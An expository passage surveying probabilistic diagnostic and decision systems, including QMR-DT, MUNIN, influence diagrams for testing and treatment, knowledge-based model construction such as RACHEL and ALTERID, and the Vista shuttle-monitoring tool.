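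*Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) describes QMR-DT, a network based on the 1986 version of INTERNIST-1. It has 534 diseases in one row, 4,040 findings in another, and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. Pathfinder assumes that a lymph node has a single disease, but QMR-DT allows a patient to have any number of diseases, and patients in internal medicine often have more than one. The noisy-OR model combines the effects of several diseases on one finding, so each arrow needs only one number.

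INTERNIST-1 already had a score for each arrow, a "frequency" from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease have the finding. Randolph Miller, one of its main developers, gave a range of probabilities for each score, and the team used the midpoints. Each finding also had an "import" from 1 to 5, for how strongly it demands an explanation. A member of the team judged 44 findings, and a straight line fitted to these judgments turned each import into the probability that a significant disease is behind the finding:

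| Score | Frequency: chance of the finding if the patient has only this disease | Import: chance that a significant disease caused the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 39% |
| 2 | 20% | 52% |
| 3 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 80% | 79% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 92% |

The import determines the finding's leak in the noisy-OR model. If the listed diseases cause the finding in a share r of all patients, and q is the probability in the last column, then

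leak = r × (1 − q) / q

If a finding has an import of 3 and the diseases cause it in 10% of patients, the leak is 0.10 × 0.35 / 0.65 = 5.4%. The conversion was rough because import explained only 41% of the variation in the judgments.

The prior probabilities came from records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. They ranged from 2% for asthma, angina and diabetes to 0.002% for a rare hormone disorder. Only about 60% of the disease names closely matched a name in the records, and gaps in the data caused at least one serious error. The records listed 3,000 patients with primary aldosteronism, a disorder of the adrenal glands, all of them women. The program therefore gave men a prior of 0 for the disease. The team discovered this when the program assigned a probability of 0 to the correct diagnosis in a test case.

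Shwe and colleagues knew that several of their assumptions were false. The network treats diseases as independent, although a narrowed aortic valve makes heart failure much more likely. It treats cirrhosis as either present or absent, so one sign of severe cirrhosis doesn't make another more likely, although it should. It also treats a history of smoking as an effect of a heart attack. The team planned to test the simple version first and then fix whichever assumptions caused the most problems.

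The translation was possible because INTERNIST-1's frequencies gave how often each disease produces a finding, which is the direction a causal network needs. Korver and Lucas (1993), in *Converting a Rule-based Expert System into a Belief Network*, found HEPAR, a program for liver disease, harder to convert because its 533 rules went from findings to conclusions. One rule took five blood-test results and concluded with a certainty factor of 0.60 that the trouble was in the liver cells, and with 0.25 that it was a blocked bile duct. Such a rule doesn't contain the probability of each result given each disorder. Korver and Lucas could reuse HEPAR's list of variables but had to gather much of the medical knowledge again, and they converted only part of the system.

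### Why exact calculation failed

Each of the 534 diseases may be present or absent, which gives 2⁵³⁴ combinations to add up. Shwe and colleagues calculated that a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to do this.

Heckerman (2016), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, a paper from 1989, found a much faster exact method called quickscore. It exploits the fact that absent findings are easy to handle. Because the noisy-OR model treats the diseases' failures to cause a finding as independent, the sum over all combinations of diseases collapses (ignoring leaks) into a product with one factor per disease:

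Pr(f absent) = Π [ Pr(f absent | only dᵢ) × Pr(dᵢ) + Pr(no dᵢ) ]

Findings that are present don't split up in this way, but quickscore can express them through absent ones. For two findings f and g,

Pr(f and g present) = 1 − Pr(f absent) − Pr(g absent) + Pr(both absent)

Each term on the right is one of the easy products. Two present findings require four terms, and each additional finding doubles the number of terms. Nine findings require 512 terms, which a Macintosh II computed in less than a minute. Beyond about 15 findings, rounding errors made the answers unreliable, because the program was adding and subtracting numbers near 1 to reach a result smaller than 10⁻¹⁹.

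Hard cases have many more findings than that. In their 1999 paper *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) used a standard set of difficult teaching cases with a median of 36 positive findings. They estimated that quickscore would take an average of 50 years per case.

### Two approximations

Shwe and colleagues used random sampling to estimate the probability of each disease. On each trial, the program picks a set of diseases at random and calculates how probable the patient's findings would be given exactly those diseases. It uses that probability as the trial's weight. After many trials, it estimates the probability of a disease as the share of the total weight that comes from trials that included the disease.

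The program starts with about 20 candidate diseases from a quick, rough method and picks those more often, because picking diseases according to their prior probabilities would waste nearly every trial on diseases that don't fit the patient. It then corrects the weights to compensate for the extra picks. As the estimates improve, it shifts its picks toward the diseases that look probable. In tests, this adjustment mattered more than the initial list of candidates. A run of 40,000 trials took 94 minutes on average, whereas QMR needed 5 to 20 seconds.

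Jaakkola and Jordan replaced the difficult part of the formula with something simpler. Suppose a disease causes a finding with probability q when it is the only cause. Give that disease a strength of −ln(1 − q), and let x be the total strength of the diseases present, plus a similar term for the leak. The finding is then absent with probability e⁻ˣ, which splits into one factor per disease. It is present with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ, which doesn't split. But for any positive number ξ there is a constant c such that

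1 − e⁻ˣ ≤ e^(ξx − c)

whatever the value of x. The right side does split, so using it in place of the left removes the finding's links between diseases. The result is an upper bound on the true probability, and the program chooses ξ to make the bound as tight as it can. Unlike sampling, this gives the same answer on every run.

### How QMR-DT compared with QMR

Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991), in a companion paper with the same title, ran both programs on 23 cases from a continuing-education service for physicians. They also ran a version of QMR-DT that assumes the patient has exactly one disease, which makes exact calculation easy. The table shows in how many cases each program ranked the correct disease at or above a given place:

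| Correct disease ranked | QMR | QMR-DT | One-disease version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| In the top 5 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| In the top 10 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 | 23 |

The difference between QMR and QMR-DT was not statistically significant, though 23 cases are too few to reveal a modest one. The comparison also put both programs at a disadvantage. A doctor is meant to use QMR interactively, adding findings as the program prompts for them, but the test ran it only once per case. And every case had just one correct disease, so the test could not show QMR-DT's main advantage over earlier Bayesian programs, which is that it can diagnose several diseases at once. On these cases, the version that assumes a single disease did at least as well and took three seconds.

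The team then altered the network to see which numbers mattered. Giving every disease the same prior made no significant difference. This is surprising, because critics often faulted MYCIN for ignoring priors. Middleton and colleagues suggest that their priors were too inaccurate to help, that diseases occurred at different rates in the cases than in hospitals, or that the evidence outweighed the priors. The last explanation is plausible, because the average case listed 18 findings that were present and 20 that were absent.

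Making all the leaks equally tiny significantly worsened the results, and the number of correct diseases in the top 20 fell from 20 to 16. With almost no leak, a disease has to account for each finding, even the minor complaints that healthy people have.

A case of thyroid cancer shows the opposite problem. The patient had a raised level of the thyroid hormone T3, which the network did not list as an effect of the cancer, so QMR-DT ranked the cancer 57th and an inflammation of the thyroid first. The doctors who wrote the case meant the raised T3 to be a harmless effect of the patient's contraceptive pill. Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System*, a short paper from 1990, attribute the error to the missing link between the pill and the raised T3. QMR also lacked this link, but its cruder scoring penalized the cancer less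 for the unexplained hormone and ranked it second.

### MUNIN

MUNIN, a European project that began in the 1980s, diagnoses diseases of the nerves and muscles from electromyography (EMG), which records their electrical activity. Its network linked each disease to the test results through the disease's mechanism, such as damage to nerve fibers. Andreassen (1987) explains in *MUNIN* that this structure reduced thousands of conditional probabilities to a manageable number. The network could also detect cases its knowledge did not cover.

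MUNIN is smaller than QMR-DT, with more than 1,000 nodes and about 2,500 arrows, but the pattern of arrows matters more than their number. MUNIN's arrows are sparse enough for exact methods based on clusters of nodes. In QMR-DT, one finding can link dozens of diseases, and the largest cluster typically had about 150 nodes in Jaakkola and Jordan's hard cases.

Diagnosing several nerve diseases in the same patient was still difficult for MUNIN. In *A heuristic method for diagnosing multiple diseases in complex medical domains*, Olesen and Andreassen (1996) divided the network into smaller areas and worked through increasingly complex ones, keeping only the plausible diagnoses at each step. They report that the method found three diseases in one patient.

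*Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the expert EMG assistant MUNIN* describes a test on 30 cases from seven specialists. For 19 of them, the standard was the diagnosis of the specialist who supplied the case. For the other 11, the specialists tried to agree on a diagnosis through discussion. They concluded that MUNIN "performed at the same level as an experienced neurophysiologist" and handled conflicting findings well. That is a good result for so large a network, but the same specialists supplied the cases, set the standard and judged the results. The project's most lasting product may be HUGIN, a program for building such networks. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, HUGIN was produced by the project and then went on sale.

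### Deciding whether to test and treat

Díez uses a small example to teach health professionals how an influence diagram recommends a test or a treatment. A disease affects 7% of patients. A test detects 91% of those who have it and gives a false positive in 3% of those who don't. The doctor decides whether to order the test, sees any result, and then decides whether to treat. The outcomes score as follows, and the test takes 2 points off each:

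| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 80 | 90 |
| Do not treat | 30 | 100 |

The diagram has six nodes: the disease, the test result, the two decisions, and separate value nodes for the patient's health and the burden of the test. Treatment gains 50 points for a patient with the disease and costs 10 for one without, so it is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 10/60, or 16.7%. A positive result raises the probability from 7% to 69.5%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.7%. The doctor should therefore treat patients who test positive and nobody else:

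| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Test, and treat patients with a positive result | 96.0 |
| Neither test nor treat | 95.1 |
| Treat everybody without testing | 89.3 |

Díez argues that such a diagram is more flexible than a printed guideline because a doctor can change its numbers to suit the place and the patient. In this example, the test is worthwhile only if between 5.0% and 54.2% of patients have the disease. A clinic where 4% have it should neither test nor treat, and a specialist unit where 60% have it should treat without testing.

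The patient's preferences matter as much. Suppose another patient considers the side effects three times as bad, so that treatment lowers his utility by 30 points instead of 10. His expected utility with the test falls to 94.2, and he should decline the test, although he would still want treatment if he had a positive result. A network that stopped at the diagnosis would give both patients the same 69.5% and would not show why only one of them should take the test.

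Real treatment diagrams are much larger. Bielza and colleagues cite IctNeo, which models how a large public hospital in Madrid manages jaundice in newborns and required 5,400 utilities, compared with five numbers in Díez's example. Doctors can also query such a diagram in reverse, for example to find which patients would receive a particular treatment. This helps them check the recommendations, because they can recognize a strange group of patients more easily than an error in a table of several thousand numbers.

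### Keeping money and health apart

The patient considering bypass surgery could include the bill in his utility function. This is harder for a public insurer, which has to compare treatments for many patients and justify the price it puts on their health. Analysts therefore use one value node for cost and another for health, often measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

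Suppose each point in Díez's example is a month of healthy life, the test costs €500 and treatment costs €10,000. About 9.2% of patients test positive, so the average costs are:

| Strategy | Healthy months | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither test nor treat | 95.1 | €0 |
| Test, and treat patients with a positive result | 96.0 | €1,416 |
| Treat everybody without testing | 89.3 | €10,000 |

Treating everybody is ruled out because it costs the most and does the most harm. Testing adds 0.906 healthy months for €1,416, or about €18,800 per healthy year. An insurer should therefore fund the test if it is willing to pay €30,000 for a healthy year, but not if it is willing to pay only €15,000.

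If λ is the most the insurer will pay for a unit of health, the analyst can merge the two value nodes into one:

net benefit = λ × health − cost

The diagram is then an ordinary influence diagram, which any standard method will solve. But λ is a political choice, which the analyst may not know or want to make. Without λ, she can't settle even the last decision, because treating a patient with a positive result gains 31.7 months for €10,000 and is worthwhile only if λ is above about €315 a month. She can instead solve the diagram for every λ and report where the best strategy changes. Here it changes once, at €1,563 a month. With more tests and treatments there can be many such points, and the insurer can look up the best strategy for its own λ.

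When Díez described the course in 2004, his group was using Elvira, a free program from several Spanish universities, to build cost-effectiveness diagrams for lung cancer, head injuries and infections in terminally ill patients.

### Illnesses that last for years

In a chronic illness, the patient's condition changes and the doctor may reconsider the treatment many times. An influence diagram can represent this with a copy of the relevant nodes for each year, and an arrow from the patient's state in one year to the state in the next. Each year also has a value node for the patient's health that year.

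If next year's state depends only on this year's state and treatment, the analyst can instead use a Markov model, which can apply the same table every year. Suppose an illness kills 20% of patients each year, and a drug halves that rate but makes each year only 80% as good as a healthy one. Counting the year of death as a full year, untreated patients live 1/0.20 = 5 years on average. Treated patients live 1/0.10 = 10 years, equivalent to 8 healthy ones, so the drug is worthwhile. A spreadsheet can do this calculation, so there is no need to draw the same three nodes thirty times.

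In a Markov model, what happens next depends only on the patient's current state. If the drug works less well in patients who have already relapsed, the analyst has to split "ill" into "ill for the first time" and "ill again", and the number of states grows with every such detail. In an influence diagram, the analyst can add an arrow from the earlier relapse instead. The diagram also shows more clearly what the doctor will know at each visit. But under the no-forgetting assumption, which says that the doctor remembers all earlier observations and decisions, the policy for the last visit has to cover every possible history. A full diagram can therefore become too large to solve when the treatment keeps changing. A Markov model is simpler when the treatment is fixed at the start.

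### Why doctors kept their trees

Influence diagrams spread slowly in medicine. Díez wrote in 2004 that they were still rarely used, even in medical research, and invited readers to check any issue of *Medical Decision Making*. Most articles and books on medical decisions used only decision trees. Stephen Pauker and John Wong reviewed influence diagrams in medicine in 2005 and, according to Bielza and colleagues, found that trees still dominated the medical literature for unclear reasons.

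Familiarity probably explains the use of decision trees in medicine better than speed does. Trees date from the late 1950s, more than twenty years before influence diagrams, and a doctor who learned them from a textbook could read the trees in the journals. Many published problems are also small. The tree for Díez's example has 12 endpoints, fits on a page, and needs no artificial "no result" value. Trees were once faster for some problems, but according to Díez, newer algorithms had made influence diagrams at least as fast for all of them, and usually much faster.

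Díez's remedy was to teach health professionals. More than 1,000 enrolled in the first seven years of his group's distance-learning course, which covers both kinds of diagram, and over half passed. Two former students went on to help build the diagrams for lung cancer and head injuries. Díez hoped that doctors would become "active decision analysts" instead of following guidelines written by others. But he says that adapting a diagram to one patient takes a lot of medical knowledge, communication skill and intuition. For a busy doctor, following a guideline is also much faster than asking a patient how bad each side effect would be.

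## Programs that build a diagram for each case

A patient who wants advice that fits his circumstances can hire a decision analyst. Heckerman cites Howard's 1990 estimate that someone considering coronary bypass surgery would pay about $5,000 for the analyst's help. An expert system is much cheaper per patient because many users share the cost of one model, but that model has to suit all of them.

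A diagram for a single decision can leave out factors whose values are already known. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) describes an airline that receives a report of smoke from an engine. The airline can replace the engine at once, which is expensive but will probably keep the flight on schedule, or try a cheaper repair with the engine still on the plane, which may fail and cause a delay. The chance of leaving on time also depends on how soon the flight departs, whether the airport has spare parts, how old the aircraft is and how busy the mechanics are. For one flight on one day, all of these are known, so the analyst can account for them in the probabilities without adding them to the diagram.

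A program that advises on every flight can keep a single diagram and let the user enter the details of each case, as Intellipath does for lymph nodes. Wellman and colleagues think this works for a large and stable group of similar decisions. It fails when the cases differ in structure, for instance when one airport has a spare aircraft and so offers an extra alternative. An influence diagram also cannot express a general statement such as "bearing faults cause smoke" without a separate copy of the nodes for every engine.

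Their alternative is knowledge-based model construction, in which a program stores general facts and relationships, then selects the relevant ones for each new case and assembles them into a diagram.

### RACHEL

In the 1980s, Samuel Holtzman built RACHEL at Stanford to help infertile couples and their physicians choose a treatment. Holtzman and Breese divide a consultation with RACHEL into three phases. The program first picks one of several ready-made preference models, based on the main features of the decision, and fills it in with the couple's answers. It then constructs a diagram that gives the probability of each outcome under each treatment. Finally, it solves the diagram and lets the user change it and solve it again.

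Unlike MYCIN's if-then rules, RACHEL's help build an influence diagram for each case. One rule applies when a man is considering an operation to tie off a vein from the testicle. If he is in good health and two named doctors will perform the surgery and the anesthesia, the rule adds an arrow from the surgery decision to a chance node for complications. It sets the probability of complications at 0.2% with surgery and 0 without. The rule does not recommend for or against the operation, and it needs no certainty factor because the diagram's probabilities represent the uncertainty.

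The couple can override a rule or supply missing numbers. If they can afford a leading surgeon from abroad, the rule about the two named doctors doesn't apply, and a system like RACHEL can prompt someone who knows the surgeon's record for new probabilities. Heckerman considers such systems most useful when unusual circumstances are common and when people's preferences vary widely, as the desire for a baby does.

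RACHEL begins with preferences because, according to Holtzman and Breese, people are good at listing what is relevant to a decision and bad at picking out what is important. For example, a car buyer who cares about fuel economy and never does his own repairs should look at the mileage ratings. He can leave metric bolts out of his model, even though they are relevant to owning the car.

*Decision-model construction with multilevel influence diagrams* (Wu and Poh, 2000) reports that RACHEL, an experimental system, could build only diagrams with a single decision node that had no parents. RACHEL therefore couldn't represent a second treatment decision that depends on how the first treatment turns out. Users also had to know the basics of decision analysis and a notation from formal logic, and had trouble correcting mistakes in what they typed.

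### From a query to a diagram

Jack Breese's ALTERID, also an experimental prototype, stores knowledge about a subject and uses a general search procedure to build the diagram. Its statements contain variables, so one statement can cover many cases. For example, any DC-10 with a bearing fault has a 75% chance of producing heavy smoke, and any DC-10 without one has a 1% chance. Other types of aircraft can have their own figures. Other statements record definite facts, prior probabilities, or what the decision maker will know when she makes a choice.

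Breese and Tse (2013), in *Integrating Logical and Probabilistic Reasoning for Decision Making*, a paper from the 1980s, explain the search. Suppose the physician's numbers are in the knowledge base as statements about any patient, and she asks the program to maximize utility for Mr. Lee. The program keeps a list of quantities it still has to explain, which at first contains only his utility, U. It takes one quantity at a time and looks for a statement about it:

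| Quantity | What the program finds | What it adds | Still to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | scores that depend on T, D and P | value node U | T, D, P |
| T | a choice made knowing S | decision node T, arrow to U | S, D, P |
| S | probabilities given P | chance node S, arrow to T | P, D, P |
| P | probabilities given D | chance node P, arrow to S | D, D, P |
| D | a prior of 10% | chance node D, arrow to P | D, P |
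| D | a node already in the diagram | arrow to U | P |
| P | a node already in the diagram | arrow to U | nothing |

The result is the physician's original diagram, with five nodes and six arrows, which the program can solve by removing nodes in the usual way.

For another patient, the same statements can produce a different diagram. The program tries to prove each quantity by ordinary logic before using probabilities. If a biopsy has shown that Mr. Lee has D, the program treats this as a fact and gives D no node. The diagram shrinks to four nodes, and the best policy is now to treat him even if he doesn't have the symptom, since treating scores 9.2 and not treating scores 0.4.

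A statement can also have a condition attached. In Breese and Tse's example, tomorrow's weather depends on today's, but the probabilities are different if there is a temperature inversion. The program uses the second set of probabilities only if it can prove that there is an inversion.

A backward search from the query can miss evidence that is an effect of the quantity in question. If an airline asks whether a DC-10 engine has a bearing fault, the search stops when it finds the prior probability of such faults in the knowledge base. ALTERID therefore also searches forward from each node for known facts relevant to the answer, such as a report of heavy smoke. If 2% of these engines had bearing faults, the report would raise the probability of a fault to 60%.

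A large knowledge base could still produce an unwieldy diagram. Henrion and colleagues explain that ALTERID adds quantities in steps and uses sensitivity analysis to decide where to add more. A human analyst refines a model in much the same way.

### When statements conflict

Breese and Tse's program looks for the smallest diagram that answers the query, so it uses a prior probability if it finds one and looks for parents only if it doesn't. This can lead to a wrong recommendation even when every number is correct. Suppose someone adds the true statement that 21.5% of patients have P. The program will now give P this prior and leave out the arrow from D to P, which makes D and P independent in the diagram. For a patient with the symptom, treating then scores 5.38 and not treating 5.53, so the program wrongly recommends not treating.

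Breese and Tse acknowledge that one knowledge base can yield several models of the same thing, and that their method cannot reconcile them. They suggest adding conditions that specify when each statement applies, or leaving a person to interpret the different results.

Breese proved that if the statements are consistent and the finished diagram has no cycles, any chance or decision node that the program left out is irrelevant to the decision. Heckerman points out that this result depends heavily on the statements being consistent. Checking even purely logical rules for consistency is NP-hard, and checking rules about probability and utility is harder still. Whenever a rule changes, experts may need to reread the entire knowledge base.

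Heckerman would rather build one large diagram for the whole class of decisions, even if some of its numbers are missing. The builders can then see where the gaps are and inspect the diagram before and after each change. This approach works well for diagnosing lymph node diseases, because the list of diseases rarely changes. It is less helpful for an airline whose alternatives differ from one airport to the next, and Heckerman accepts that some classes of decision won't fit in a single coherent diagram.

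### Choosing the level of detail

In medicine, some chain of associations connects almost any event to any other, so the hardest part of building a diagram automatically is deciding what to leave out. Wellman's SUDO-PLANNER, a program for planning medical treatment, starts with a very general diagram and adds detail gradually. It uses the signs of influences (positive or negative) instead of numbers.

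Wellman and colleagues trace its work on a patient with an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery:

1. The program starts with a single arrow, marked with a minus, from the size of the aneurysm to value. It takes this from a general rule that more severe disease is worse for the patient.
2. It replaces the arrow with a more detailed path, in which a larger aneurysm is more likely to rupture and a rupture lowers value.
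3. It narrows "aneurysm rupture" to the rupture of an abdominal aneurysm.
4. It searches backward for anything else that affects such a rupture, and finds surgical repair.

At this point one arrow summarizes the effect of repair on value, but the arrow's sign is unknown. If the program can determine the sign, it can conclude that the surgeon should operate on aneurysms above a certain size. It can do this without listing every way surgery can harm a patient, but it would need numbers to find that size.

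General and specific knowledge can conflict. SUDO-PLANNER's knowledge base links blood vessel repair in general to a higher risk of stroke, but one such operation, endarterectomy, lowers the risk by treating diseased arteries. The program uses the more specific path when it evaluates endarterectomy.

Wu and Poh's prototype lets the user decide how much detail to include. It first shows the simplest diagram for a subject, which for stock-market investment has one decision and one uncertain quantity. When the user clicks on a node, the program lists the allowed changes. In a sample session, the user adds "market fluctuation" and "investment environment" as parents of the investment's result, and later splits "general economic indicators" into its parts, keeping interest rates and the risk premium but not inflation or industrial production.

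Each change has to leave the other probabilities as they were. If the simple diagram gives P a probability of 21.5%, the program can add D as a parent only if P's probabilities, averaged over the states of D, still give that figure, as in 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.215. Splitting a node is more questionable. Experts give each part a weight, and if the user keeps only some parts, the program scales up their weights to total 1. If interest rates had a weight of 0.3 and the risk premium 0.1, and the user kept only those two, their weights would become 0.75 and 0.25. A user who leaves out inflation to keep the diagram small may therefore also change the diagram's probabilities.

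### Circuit boards and turbines

IDES, a tool from the University of California at Berkeley, keeps one diagram and cuts it down for each question. Agogino and Rege explain in *IDES* that the user's question determines the value node, and the program deletes every node that has no bearing on it. One module collects the structure and the numbers from the expert. Before the program does any arithmetic, another module works out the order in which to remove the nodes.

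One example is a microcomputer that fails its final test on an assembly line. The logic board is faulty in 5% of machines and the input/output board in 1%, independently, and the test fails if either is faulty. The probability of failure is therefore 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95%, and the logic board is faulty in 0.05 / 0.0595, or 84%, of the failures.

The factory also has to decide which board to send for repair first. Starting with the logic board wastes a check in the 16% of failures where only the input/output board is faulty, while starting with the input/output board wastes one in 83% of failures. The technician should start with the logic board unless checking it costs more than about five times as much as checking the other. IDES was a tool for developing expert systems, and this example is a tutorial rather than a record of its use in a factory.

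Besides GEMS, the system for electric generators, engineers built diagnostic networks for turbines. Henrion and colleagues show part of a network for a small gas turbine, the auxiliary power unit of a commercial aircraft. The network includes failures of the sensors as well as the engine, so a low oil-pressure signal can mean low pressure or a broken sensor. By 1991 the system was at least a running prototype, with a working screen on which a user could choose what to check next and see the most probable faults. In the foreword to Heckerman's book, Edward Shortliffe mentions two more systems, one for repairing jet engines and one for finding out why power-station turbines are running inefficiently. Both used the partitions Heckerman invented for Pathfinder.

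### Vista at Mission Control

Vista came closer to practical use, in work where mistakes could have very serious consequences. It helped flight controllers in Houston monitor the space shuttle's orbital maneuvering engines, which put the shuttle into orbit and brought it out again. An experienced controller can usually recognize a fault from the sensor readings, but this is much harder when an earlier failure has disabled many of the sensors.

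Barry, Horvitz and colleagues describe two versions of Vista in *Vista Goes Online*. Vista-I was a prototype. Vista-II ran on mission-control workstations with live shuttle data, and was in final testing before certification when they wrote the paper.

The shuttle had two of these engines, so Vista-II loaded two copies of the same Bayesian network and connected each to one engine's sensors. It turned each reading into a level such as "low", "nominal" or "high" and recalculated the probability of every fault whenever a level changed. It then calculated the expected utility of continuing the burn, stopping it, and switching to each of two backup configurations.

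The controller used menus to specify details of the situation, such as whether the burn was critical and what backup remained, and the program switched to a matching set of utilities. It displayed the four expected utilities and left the choice to the controller.

Barry and colleagues got the prior probabilities and utilities by surveying the flight controllers responsible for these burns, and report that the numbers worked extremely well in testing. But the utilities mostly reflected which response experienced controllers felt was right for each fault. Vista-II could therefore combine uncertain evidence better than a controller under pressure, but it could not show that the usual response to a known fault was wrong.

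The program also had a setting that stopped all updating once a fault's probability reached a threshold, such as 80%. Some faults look clear at first but later produce readings that resemble a different fault, so the first diagnosis is the better one. The setting is a practical remedy for a network that does not represent how a fault develops, but it makes the program ignore later readings even when the first diagnosis was wrong.

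Vista also adjusted how much detail the controllers saw. It showed a brief summary while every fault was improbable and switched to a detailed display when the probability of any fault passed a threshold, though the controller could override this. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) extended this idea with two measures, the expected value of revealed information and the expected value of displayed information. The computer may have a reading that the controller has not noticed, but every extra number on the screen takes time to read.
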